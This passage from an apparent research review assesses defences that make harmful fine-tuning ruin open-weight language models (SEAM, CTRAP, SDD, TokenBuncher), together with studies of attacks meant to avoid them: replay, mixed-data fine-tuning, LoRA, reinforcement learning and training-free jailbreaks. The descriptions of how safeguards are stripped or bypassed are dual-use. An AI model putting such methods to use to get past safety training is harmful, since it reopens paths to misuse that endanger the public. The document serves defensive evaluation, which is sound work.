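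Multiple-choice tests can also make a recovery look more complete than it is. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the attack recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to unlearning on questions with four options. When the model had to supply the missing fact itself, unlearning had reduced its accuracy from 25.7% to 14.5%, and the attack raised it only to 18.2%, recovering about a third of the loss. Someone using the model would usually have to ask open questions, so the one-third recovery is probably closer to what they would get.

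Real misuse would require more than facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that it may require using tools and interpreting images, and a long project would also require planning and noticing mistakes. Forgetting might harm these abilities before it harms factual knowledge. Ding and Wang's medical training lowered mathematics scores the most, and TAR lowered school mathematics scores far more than MMLU scores. Neither case involved an attack that recovered hazardous knowledge, but both show that a model can lose much of its reasoning ability while keeping most of its factual knowledge.

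If the same happened in a recovery attack, the WMDP-Bio score could return to its original level even though the model had become much less able to use the knowledge. TamperTest measured general ability alongside WMDP-Bio, but it too relied on short test questions. The filtered models that O'Brien's team built are poorly suited to a harder test, because they scored only about 20 points above guessing on MMLU before any attack and the team had not trained them to hold a conversation or act as agents. Researchers would need a filtered model that could plan well before the attack to find out whether relearning damages planning.

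## Defences that make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

Fine-tuning attacks on ordinary models often leave most of their general ability intact, so several teams have tried adding a collapse trap before release. The trap leaves the model useful for normal work but makes harmful fine-tuning destroy its general ability. If it works, the attacker ends up with either a model that still refuses or one that can't help with anything.

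### Self-destructing models

The idea began as an attempt to raise the attacker's costs. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a pretrained model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well to start from scratch. They measured the benefit of having the pretrained model as

benefit = P(pretrained, n) − P(random, n)

Here P is the best score the attacker can reach on the harmful task with n training examples, starting from either the pretrained weights or random ones. The defence fully succeeds when the benefit is zero or less, meaning that the model is no better than an untrained network as a starting point for that task. The model doesn't have to break, despite the name "self-destructing". A similar measure compares the computing needed to reach a given score, but the team tested only the measure based on scores.

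Meta-learned adversarial censoring is a training method that repeatedly simulates an attack. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, then adjusts the original weights to make that attack less successful while keeping the model good at a task the developer wants. TAR later adapted this approach to large language models.

Henderson and colleagues tried the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The defence was meant to keep the model able to identify each person's profession while making it hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. After the defence, attackers who could try 50 combinations of settings did about as well as they would have with random weights. Simulating only 16 steps of fine-tuning protected against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removed information about gender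 without simulating any fine-tuning, failed once the attacker fine-tuned the model. The defended model remained good at identifying professions, but the defence had included training on that task, so the result is little evidence that its other abilities were preserved.

### How SEAM works

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that defences which only raise the cost of an attack will fail against a stronger one, because the gradient on harmful data still leads towards a model that complies. Their method, SEAM, tries to make every step along that gradient damage general ability. It trains the model to minimize

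L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β L_trap

where α and β set the weight of the second and third terms. The trap itself is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

L_trap = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimizing it pushes them toward opposite directions. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the attacker's step size is 0.1. If the cosine is 0.2, a step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the general loss by 0.02, slightly improving general ability. If SEAM brings the cosine to −0.9, the same step raises the general loss by 0.09.

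The cosine depends only on the directions of the gradients, so if b is very short at the released weights, a brief attack might still end before much damage builds up.

The unlearning term makes the attack take more steps, which gives the trap more time to degrade the model. The term is the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so minimizing it makes the model worse at predicting them, and the attacker starts further from the goal. Minimizing it can also easily damage the model's other abilities, so Wang and colleagues use a logarithm to limit the term.

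L_refuse is the loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote in reply to the same harmful prompts. The team calls it the utility-preservation term, although it uses no ordinary instructions. In their tests, this term protected general ability better than training on ordinary instructions did. They think it counteracts the unlearning term and keeps the model's internal representation of harmful prompts stable.

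The trap term is hard to minimize because its cosine is computed from gradients, so finding how it changes with each weight requires second derivatives. The full matrix of these, the Hessian, would have about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

SEAM avoids this table by estimating how a gradient changes in a single direction v:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] ÷ ε

Here g(θ) is the gradient at the current weights and ε is a small distance. If one entry of the gradient is 2.000 at the current weights and 2.003 after a move of 0.001 along v, it is changing at a rate of 3. The gradient of the trap term needs only two such estimates:

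∇L_trap = Hₐ(b̂ − câ) ÷ ‖a‖ + H_b(â − cb̂) ÷ ‖b‖

Here â and b̂ are the two gradients scaled to length 1, c is the cosine of the angle between them, and Hₐ and H_b are the Hessians of the harmful and general losses. Each bracket is the part of one scaled gradient that is perpendicular to the other. SEAM calculates four gradients at each step for this term, two at the current weights and two a short distance away.

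Wang and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. But if ε is too small, the two gradients are so similar that rounding errors distort their difference. In their tests, values of ε that were too small or too large either weakened the trap or damaged the model before any attack. Even with the estimate, including the trap term made SEAM's training take about three times as long.

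### SEAM's results

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used 4,000 harmful questions and answers and 4,000 ordinary instructions to build the defence into the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples it had not seen, at five learning rates. They measured harmfulness with an automatic classifier and general ability as the average of four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Guessing would score roughly 25% on these tests. Before the attacks, the undefended model scored 51.6 for general ability and the defended one 50.8, and both scored 5.0 for harmfulness. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

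| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the highest rate, the undefended model lost less than 3% of its general score, while the defended model lost 48%, which left it barely above guessing. TamperBench sets a limit of a 10% loss. Only the attack at the lowest rate kept the defended model within that limit, and that attack did not make it more harmful.

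The harmfulness scores are low for different reasons at different learning rates. The model still refused in fluent English in sample replies after the attack at the second rate. After the attack at the fourth rate, it produced long strings of common words such as "to" and "the", which the classifier counted as harmless.

Tests that removed one term at a time support the team's explanation. Without the trap term, attacks left general ability largely unchanged. With the trap term at a hundredth of its usual weight, the model attacked at the fourth rate scored 67.5 for harmfulness and 47.3 for general ability, close to the result with no defence. Removing the unlearning term made the collapse less severe. Without the refusal term, the model scored close to chance before any attack.

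The results were less clear-cut on four newer Llama and Qwen models with 3–8 billion parameters. All four collapsed at the highest learning rate, but two were compromised at lower rates by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires a score above 10 for harmfulness and above 30 for general ability. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 17.5 for harmfulness and 40.4 for general ability, and the 8-billion-parameter one reached 12.6 and 35.5. The defence still left the attacker much worse off, because both models lost at least a fifth of their general score and their undefended versions scored above 75 for harmfulness after the same attacks.

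The trap also partly worked against kinds of harm that were not used to build it. The team built a version from half of the dataset's 14 categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other half. At the highest learning rate, general ability again fell to 26.6. At the lowest, harmfulness rose slightly, from 3.8 to 11.7, while general ability barely fell, from 50.9 to 49.7.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not ruin the defended Llama-2 model. It learned to classify the sentiment of sentences and the topics of news stories about as well as the undefended model. After training, it scored 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with the undefended model's 18.8%, and was slightly better at following instructions. Training on exam questions in mathematics and logic, medicine, or law and politics gave results within 1.5 points of the undefended model's. When the defended model was trained to answer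 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its general score rose from 50.8 to 52.4.

### CTRAP and the fixed word

SEAM makes the model worse at ordinary tasks without specifying what it should become. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify the ruined state directly. Their collapsed model predicts the same word, such as "error", whatever the text before it. The collapse loss is

L_collapse(θ) = average of −log p(e | context; θ)

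where e is the fixed word and the average covers every position in a set of ordinary conversations. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6 if the model gives the word a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 if it gives it a probability of 0.9. A low value means the model is close to collapse.

CTRAP trains the model to minimize

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ))

The first term of CTRAP's objective trains the released model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The second takes one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, of size α, and measures how close the new weights are to collapse. The released model is meant to work well but start to fail as soon as someone trains it on harmful answers. TAR also simulates attacks, but its objective only rewards keeping the attacked model bad at the hazardous task, while CTRAP's directly rewards the loss of general ability.

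Simulating one step of an attack takes little compute, but a real attack takes many steps. The collapse therefore has to continue through steps that the developer's training never simulated. The size of the simulated step also mattered in tests. With the size that Yi and colleagues chose, 2.2% of replies were harmful after a small attack, compared with 8–12% for the smaller and larger sizes they tried.

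CTRAP was designed with hosted fine-tuning in mind. The tests on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, used between 100 and 500 fine-tuning examples, all harmful. After the largest attack, 65.5% of the undefended model's replies were harmful, compared with 11.3% with CTRAP and 58.0% with the best of four other defences. Averaged over all five attack sizes, CTRAP reduced the rate from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B.

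These results show that CTRAP reduces harmful output, but the evidence that it does so by causing a general collapse is weaker. The main results don't include general-ability scores after an attack. In one sample reply, the model writes "There are no" and then repeats "error" many times, as intended. But the share of harmful replies from Gemma rose from 2.5% to 11.3% as the attack grew from 300 to 500 examples, which should not happen if the collapse deepens with further training. The paper also describes the collapse loss as rising in the training curves when the trap is triggered, although by the formula it should fall as the fixed word becomes more likely.

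In the team's tests, CTRAP made little difference to the accuracy customers would get from fine-tuning on harmless data. Averaged over three models, accuracy after fine-tuning was 93.7% with the defence and 93.0% without it on sentiment, 84.9% and 85.6% on news topics, and 40.7% in both cases on school mathematics. CTRAP made the initial safety training take 2.8 times as long, but the developer only has to do this training once.

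### SDD and irrelevant answers

Self-Degraded Defense (*SDD*; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needs no simulated attacks. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with well-written text about something else. For example, a request for help with bullying a child might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 8,000 such pairs, and software checks that no answer is relevant to its prompt.

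The team reasons that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's original answers less likely, so if those answers are good general writing, the attack should suppress good general writing too. But a model could stop giving biographies in reply to harmful prompts and still write one when a user asks. The paper's theorem covers a simplified model and proves only that general ability declines under some conditions.

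Harmful fine-tuning did reduce the general ability of a model defended with SDD. The defended chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 47.0 on MMLU before an attack, 49.1 after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and 29.3 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last score is 38% below the first and about four points above guessing. But Chen and colleagues don't report the undefended model's MMLU score after the same attack, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from SDD and how much from the attack alone.

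The effect on harmful answers is easier to attribute to the defence. After training on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended chat model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with none of the SDD model's. SDD reduced this share less in the base version of Llama-2-7B, from 43.3% to 18.1%.

Legitimate users of the SDD model get strange replies to requests it treats as harmful, because it gives an irrelevant answer instead of refusing. The SDD paper also includes a variant that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer, and this variant resisted attacks about as well.

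### TokenBuncher and reinforcement learning

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD all defend against supervised attacks, which train a model to copy harmful answers. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why attacks that use reinforcement learning need a different defence. They attacked an undefended 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with both methods. Reinforcement learning barely changed its score on school mathematics, which went from 89.4% to 89.2%. The two supervised attacks that made the model nearly as harmful lowered the score to 33.2% and 49.4%. This fits earlier findings that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and it means defenders can't rely on an attacker who uses it to damage the model by accident.

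Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between a model's answers. If all the answers to a prompt are the same, they get the same reward, and training has nothing to favour. TokenBuncher therefore trains the model to give nearly the same answer to a harmful prompt every time. It does this by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of each possible next word w. Two equally likely words have an entropy of about 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient an attacker can use is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy. During this training, a KL penalty on harmless prompts keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

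Low entropy only slows the start of the attack, and in the team's first version, harmful words became likely again once the attack had weakened the refusal. The team added a second part, the trap, which gives the preferred word a target probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 at random over all the other words. This barely affects normal replies, but an attack that moves probability away from the refusal amplifies the random noise, and the model should then produce gibberish.

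After attacks with four kinds of reinforcement learning, the undefended Qwen model gave harmful replies to 43–46% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. With TokenBuncher, the figure never exceeded 1.3%. On WMDP questions rewritten to make their malicious purpose explicit, the attacks raised the undefended model's accuracy from 15% to 63–65%, while the model defended with TokenBuncher scored 4–8%.

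This second test comes closer to measuring hazardous knowledge than the tests of the other traps do, but its score also depends on whether the model is willing to answer. The undefended model probably scored only 15% before the attack because it refused most of the questions. A low score after an attack on the TokenBuncher model could likewise mean that the model still refuses, not that the trap has destroyed its abilities.

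TokenBuncher did not prevent useful training. A defended 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned arithmetic puzzles through supervised fine-tuning and school mathematics through reinforcement learning, and it improved about as quickly as the undefended model in both cases.

### Triggers and costs

Each trap responds to a kind of change in the weights, which the developer defines by choosing examples, and not to the attacker's intentions. For SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, those examples are mostly questions about crime, violence, abuse and similar topics, and the tests after an attack also measure general harmfulness. The tests therefore cover the removal of refusals, but they don't show whether the traps would go off when an attacker tries to restore or teach specialist knowledge.

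SEAM's trap may not activate when an attacker fine-tunes the model on plain technical text about dangerous biology. In tests, the trap stayed inactive when the model was trained on medical exam questions, as a legitimate user would want. The technical text may look more like those questions than like the harmful conversations used to build the trap. A developer could add such text to the harmful examples, but opposing the gradients on it might also penalize training on harmless biology, which relies on many of the same facts.

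The traps also differ in how much they degrade the model for people who never attack it. SEAM lowered the general score of Llama-2-7B by less than a point but lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 61.5 to 55.2, a loss of about 10%. Feng and colleagues measured larger losses when they applied the defences to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives scores before any attack, in per cent. The last column is the share of safe requests that the model answered in a test where some requests only sound dangerous.

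| Defence | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 98.4 |
| SEAM | 36.4 | 38.6 | 47.1 | 59.6 |
| CTRAP | 60.2 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 80.0 |
| TokenBuncher | 87.6 | 72.8 | 56.1 | 96.0 |

In the SEAM paper, Wang and colleagues found that the same Qwen model lost only 2.6 points. Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each of the newer models, while Feng's team used default settings for every defence except their own. The general score in the SEAM paper also comes from multiple-choice tests, whereas the mathematics tests in Feng's study require the model to write out a solution. TAR also lowered mathematics scores far more than scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A developer considering SEAM or CTRAP would need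 to tune it for the model in question and test the model's written reasoning before release.

The main experiments on these four traps used models with at most 9 billion parameters, although Feng's team also tested TokenBuncher on a 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models may have more ways to learn a harmful task without losing other abilities, which would make a trap harder to build, but nobody has tested SEAM on a very large model.

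Even if harmful fine-tuning completely ruins the model, an attacker who has downloaded the weights can reload the original and try a different kind of training, so the defence has to work against every attack that the attacker has the resources to try.

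## Whether attackers can avoid the built-in ruin

An attacker who suspects that a model contains a collapse trap can try training methods that protect general ability. One such method is replay, which mixes general data into the training data and works well in ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tried replay against SEAM, their trap that makes the gradients of harmful and general training oppose each other. When most of the data was general, the model kept its general ability but hardly became more harmful.

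### Replay against SEAM

Wang's team ran two tests on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, both at the second-lowest of the five learning rates in their main experiment. In the mixed-data test, they trained on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful examples, which made up 0 to 20% of the data. In the penalty test, they trained on harmful examples and added the model's loss on ordinary instructions to the training objective, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The table gives selected results, using the main experiment's measures of harmfulness and general ability.

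| Training data | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| General only | 5.0 | 51.2 | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| 5% harmful | 27.5 | 53.2 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
| 20% harmful | 76.6 | 51.5 | 9.5 | 50.8 |
| Harmful only | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Harmful, penalty weight 0.05 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 5.5 | 43.8 |
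| Harmful, penalty weight 0.20 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 9.4 | 44.6 |

With 20% harmful data, the defended model lost almost no general ability, but its harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. The penalty helped the attacker less. Even at the penalty's highest weight, general ability fell 12% from its starting score, slightly more than TamperBench's 10% limit.

A simplified calculation shows why replay can protect general ability without restoring harmful behaviour. Suppose the two gradients both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.9. With 20% harmful data, each step follows 0.2 times the harmful gradient plus 0.8 times the general one. The progress on each task is then proportional to

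harmful: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.52

general: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.62

The model gets better at general tasks and worse at giving harmful answers. With the penalty at 0.20, each step follows the harmful gradient plus 0.2 times the general one. Progress on the general task is then −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, so general ability still declines, but 22% more slowly than without the penalty. In the experiment, the penalty reduced the loss of general ability by 23%, from 8.2 points to 6.3. The close match is probably luck, because real gradients change during training. The defended model also became somewhat more harmful with 20% harmful data, so the real gradients must have opposed each other less than in this example, either from the start or as training went on.

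These tests leave large gaps. At the learning rate the team chose, training on harmful data alone lowered the defended model's general ability by only about eight points. Higher rates had reduced it to chance, and the team did not report whether replay prevents that collapse. Neither test covered a more even balance of harmful and general data, since the mixed-data test always used mostly general data and the penalty test always gave harmful examples much more weight than general ones.

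Both tests are also forms of replay, although Wang and colleagues call the penalty a regularizer. The SEAM paper doesn't test a KL penalty, which prevented forgetting very well in ordinary fine-tuning.

Harmfulness in the defended model rose with the share of harmful data and with the penalty weight. In both tests it ended just below 10, and the team counts a capable model as compromised if it scores above that level. Three of the four harmfulness scores in the penalty test (5.5, 5.5 and 9.1) match scores in the mixed-data test exactly. That would be surprising for two different attacks, and one set may be a copying error.

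### Other ways to limit the damage

Wang's team also tried attacks that restrict how the model changes. With LoRA, the defended model's harmfulness was between 5.1 and 8.6 and its general ability was between 43.6 and 48.6. When the team froze the middle layers, general ability fell more slowly, but harmfulness never exceeded 6.7.

Fine-tuning for longer with smaller steps did not get around SEAM either. In six such runs, the highest harmfulness was 9.9, with general ability at 39.2. Three of the runs, including the two longest, ended in complete collapse. Small steps usually reduce forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, but SEAM's effect may depend only on how far the weights move in the harmful direction, however slowly.

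The team also tried to undo the trap during the attack by rewarding the model for realigning the two gradients. At the learning rate used in the replay tests, this left general ability at 35.5, lower than the 42.7 after an ordinary attack, and harmfulness at 8.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that once training has moved a model into the trap, it is hard to move it back out. Adding random noise to the gradients made little difference.

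None of these attacks produced a model that was both harmful and capable by the team's definition. This is good evidence that simple changes to an attack don't defeat SEAM on Llama-2-7B. But SEAM's designers chose the attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that future work should examine attacks built to get around SEAM while preserving the model's abilities.

### CTRAP with mixed data

Yi and colleagues ran a similar mixed-data test on CTRAP, their trap meant to make an attacked model repeat a single word. They mixed harmful examples into sentiment-classification data, at shares from 5% to 25%. At the largest share, 28.4% of replies from the undefended Gemma 2 model were harmful, compared with 3.3% with CTRAP. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over all five shares. It includes Booster, a defence meant to make each step of harmful training less effective, which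 has no collapse trap.

| Model | No defence | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.2 | 10.2 | 2.1 |

CTRAP clearly reduced harmful output, but on two of the three models Booster, which has no trap, did about as well. A low rate of harmful replies therefore doesn't show that a trap was triggered. Yi and colleagues found that the collapse developed more gradually with mixed data than with harmful data alone, which suggests that general data weakens the trap. Their main results don't include general-ability scores after these attacks, so it isn't clear whether the model stayed capable and kept refusing, as SEAM's did, or partly collapsed.

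The CTRAP test was also easier to pass because its attack was weaker. The strongest mixed-data attack in the SEAM tests raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 76.6, while the strongest in the CTRAP tests made fewer than a third of the undefended Gemma model's replies harmful.

### Results from other teams

By contrast, SEAM had almost no effect in its only independent test against mixed data. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned it on data that was 10% harmful and 90% sentiment classification. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of harmful requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

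Several differences could explain the gap between the two teams' results. Kuo's team used a newer model and trained on the mixed data for many more passes. They also built the trap from one collection of harmful conversations and attacked with another, whereas Wang's team used the same collection for both. A real attacker is unlikely to use the developer's data, so Kuo's harder test is more realistic in that respect. However, Kuo's team doesn't report whether training on harmful data alone made their version of the model collapse, so they may have built a weaker trap than the original.

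Kuo and colleagues also don't report general ability after the mixed-data attack. A high rate of harmful replies makes a total collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an attacked Qwen model scored 52.5 for harmfulness while its general ability was 25.7, about the level of guessing. Kuo's result shows that SEAM can fail to prevent harmful output, but not that the attacker ended up with a capable model.

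Hossain and colleagues provide clearer evidence about SDD, the defense that trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. They tested it with TamperBench's usual search, which limits the loss of general ability to 10%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness of the SDD models after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended models', on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended Llama model scored 0.85, so the defended one scored at least 0.81 while keeping at least 90% of its general score.

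When the team repeated part of the original SDD experiments, fine-tuning SDD-protected models on 50 or 100 harmful examples did lower their MMLU-Pro scores. In the main search, however, some versions of the attacks avoided serious damage, and selecting among the versions was enough to find them.

Hossain's team had to rebuild SDD, and their results did not exactly match the originals. They also trained with a much higher learning rate than the SDD paper used, because the original rate had little defensive effect in their tests. A better version of SDD might therefore be more resistant to attack. TamperBench did not include SEAM or CTRAP.

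Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, SDD and four defences that aren't traps by training for longer. They applied each defence to four models with 7–8 billion parameters and attacked each one at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every attack left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model.

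A model that only repeated "error" could not have scored so well on StrongREJECT, so the CTRAP model must still have produced fluent text. But it might have lost other abilities, and in several of the 72 runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. Zloczower and colleagues trained only on harmful data and did not try to preserve general ability, so an attacker who tried to preserve it might have lost less.

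They argue that each defence is designed for a limited attack, such as CTRAP's single simulated step, and that nothing maintains the protection afterwards. Further training can also change the link that SEAM and SDD are meant to create between harmful learning and general damage. This argument fits the results for CTRAP and SDD. Zloczower's team did not test SEAM, and in Wang and colleagues' longest runs, models protected by SEAM collapsed instead of becoming harmful.

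### Attacks that do not train the model

Kuo and colleagues also found that attacks involving no training, given many attempts at each request, made a SEAM-defended Llama model comply with 73–96% of harmful requests on three test sets. One of these attacks lowered the model's MMLU score only from 63.0 to 61.5. Training along the harmful gradient triggers SEAM's trap, so an attack that never follows that gradient should not set it off. In *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard also became substantially more harmful without any training.

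Wang and colleagues report the same weakness in their own paper. One attack that required no training succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% of the time against the undefended model. Further training the defended model on more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36% by making refusals harder to remove, not through the trap.

These attacks can only draw out knowledge the model already has. An attacker who wants to teach the model something new may still have to train it. A trap could therefore be more useful against knowledge recovery than against refusal removal, provided that training on specialist material triggers it.

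### Restoring a ruined model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair a model after the trap had made it collapse. They fine-tuned a collapsed Llama-2-7B model for 50 passes through 10,000 examples, using ordinary instructions, harmful examples or an equal mix of the two.

| Model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| Collapsed | 0.0 | 24.5 |
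| After training on ordinary instructions | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| After training on harmful examples | 0.1 | 24.9 |
| After training on the mixture | 0.1 | 25.8 |

The best attempt recovered 1.3 of the 27.1 points lost, or about 5%, and even that gain may be noise because all the scores are close to what random guessing would produce. Wang and colleagues say the repair used 50 times as much compute as the original attack, though their stated settings imply about 500 times as many training examples.

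The failure suggests that the collapse did more than hide the model's abilities. Some networks that seem to have forgotten a task can relearn it quickly, and this one could not. But the team reports only one set of training settings for the repair, and others might work better on a badly damaged model. Ten thousand examples is also very little data compared with pretraining. Wang and colleagues conclude that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model, which is plausible but goes well beyond what they measured.

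They argue that this cost would put off typical attackers. But an attacker who downloaded the model has no reason to repair it, because the original file is still intact. A collapse wastes only the time and computing spent on that run. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of producing a model that is both harmful and capable, then

expected cost = (cost of one run + cost of testing it) ÷ p

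For example, if a run and its test together cost $10 and one attempt in 20 succeeds, the attacker can expect to spend about $200. The cost of repairing a collapsed model doesn't appear in the formula. The trap raises the expected cost only by lowering p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it makes the attack impossible only if p is zero for every method the attacker can try. Saving copies of the model during a run reduces the waste further.

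Henderson and colleagues proposed that a self-destructing model, as released, should be no more useful to an attacker than an untrained one. The restoration experiment suggests that a collapsed model comes close to meeting this standard. But the attacker still has the original file and can start from that, so the released model itself would have to meet the standard.

The resources needed to repair a collapsed model would matter more to someone who had no other copy. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service usually don't have the original weights, but the provider does and can start the next job from an undamaged copy.

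### What a convincing test would need

Of the three traps, SEAM has the strongest published results against supervised attacks, but most of those results come from its designers. An independent team should first confirm that training on harmful data makes its copy of the defended model collapse. Otherwise, a successful attack might only show that the team had built the trap badly. The team should then run the same attacks on the defended and undefended models, and measure both harmfulness and general ability on the same saved versions of each.

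The attacks should aim to preserve general ability from the start. TamperBench applies its limit on lost ability only after the search. A stronger search would reward both harmfulness and retained ability, and would include replay, KL penalties and reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues found that supervised attacks on undefended models, even with LoRA, faced a trade-off between harmfulness and general ability. High learning rates severely damaged general ability, while low ones produced less harmful models. Reinforcement learning produced more harmful models and preserved more general ability, but the SEAM paper tests only supervised attacks.

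One repeatable success is enough to show that a trap can be avoided, but a few failed attacks are only weak evidence that it will hold. If 40 randomly chosen versions of an attack all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker would need about 14 attempts on average to succeed.

The test should also use very large models, on which nobody has tried SEAM. It should target hazardous knowledge, because the attacks on SEAM, CTRAP and SDD mostly tried to remove refusals. Zloczower and colleagues adapted a method designed to unlearn the biology in WMDP-Bio to target general harmful replies. A test of knowledge recovery would have to build the trap using technical text, attack the model with different text on the same subject, and then measure WMDP-Bio and abilities unrelated to biology. It should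 also fine-tune the defended model on harmless biology to check that the trap stays inactive.

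## Whether a damaged model is less useful for harm

A loss of general ability protects people only if it leaves an attacker less able to do harm. The argument that it does is that serious misuse requires general reasoning, and removing a model's safeguards damages that reasoning, so the attacker gains less than the model's original abilities would suggest. This argument also assumes that the damage leaves the model's reasoning too weak for what the attacker needs.

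### What serious misuse requires

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss on several abilities that serious misuse might require. In biology, these were troubleshooting experiments, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, planning, and supplying practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. Their fine-tuned model did very well on written questions and practical knowledge, but it stayed below human experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had added training data aimed at that weakness. In cybersecurity, they judged that the leading models of August 2025 still struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish.

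Wallace's team also ran the model many times on each biology question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores. An attacker may therefore be unable to make up for lost reasoning by running the model more often. But some misuse, such as writing abusive messages, needs little reasoning.

### How much accuracy a bypass costs

It is hard to check whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, then applied jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, and the model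 refused 93% of them. They measured its baseline accuracy on versions about unicorns and potions, so that errors caused by strange wording alone would not count as damage.

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ baseline accuracy

This resembles the formula for collateral loss, but it measures ability on the refused subject itself and counts only the questions the model answers.

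Among prompting attacks, accuracy fell most when a second language model rewrote the request. One such attack cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, the same attack reduced accuracy by more than 80%, and translating the questions reduced it by more than 40%. Prompts filled with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, and a simple counter-instruction did not reduce it at all. The largest drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%.

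An attack that causes little loss of general ability isn't always useful. One attack preserved accuracy on the biology questions but got an answer less than 20% of the time. The Llama model normally answers 79% of those questions correctly, so an attacker who asked each question once would get correct answers to about 16% at most.

Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in both subjects, but the test was close to a best case for the attacker because Nikolić's team trained the model on correct answers to legitimate questions in the subject they then tested. The training may have improved the model's knowledge of that subject, and the results don't show whether its other abilities declined.

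In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss of general ability. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed, but another model's ratings of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10–30 percentage points. The team scored WMDP-Bio by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so a model could score well without being able to write a good answer.

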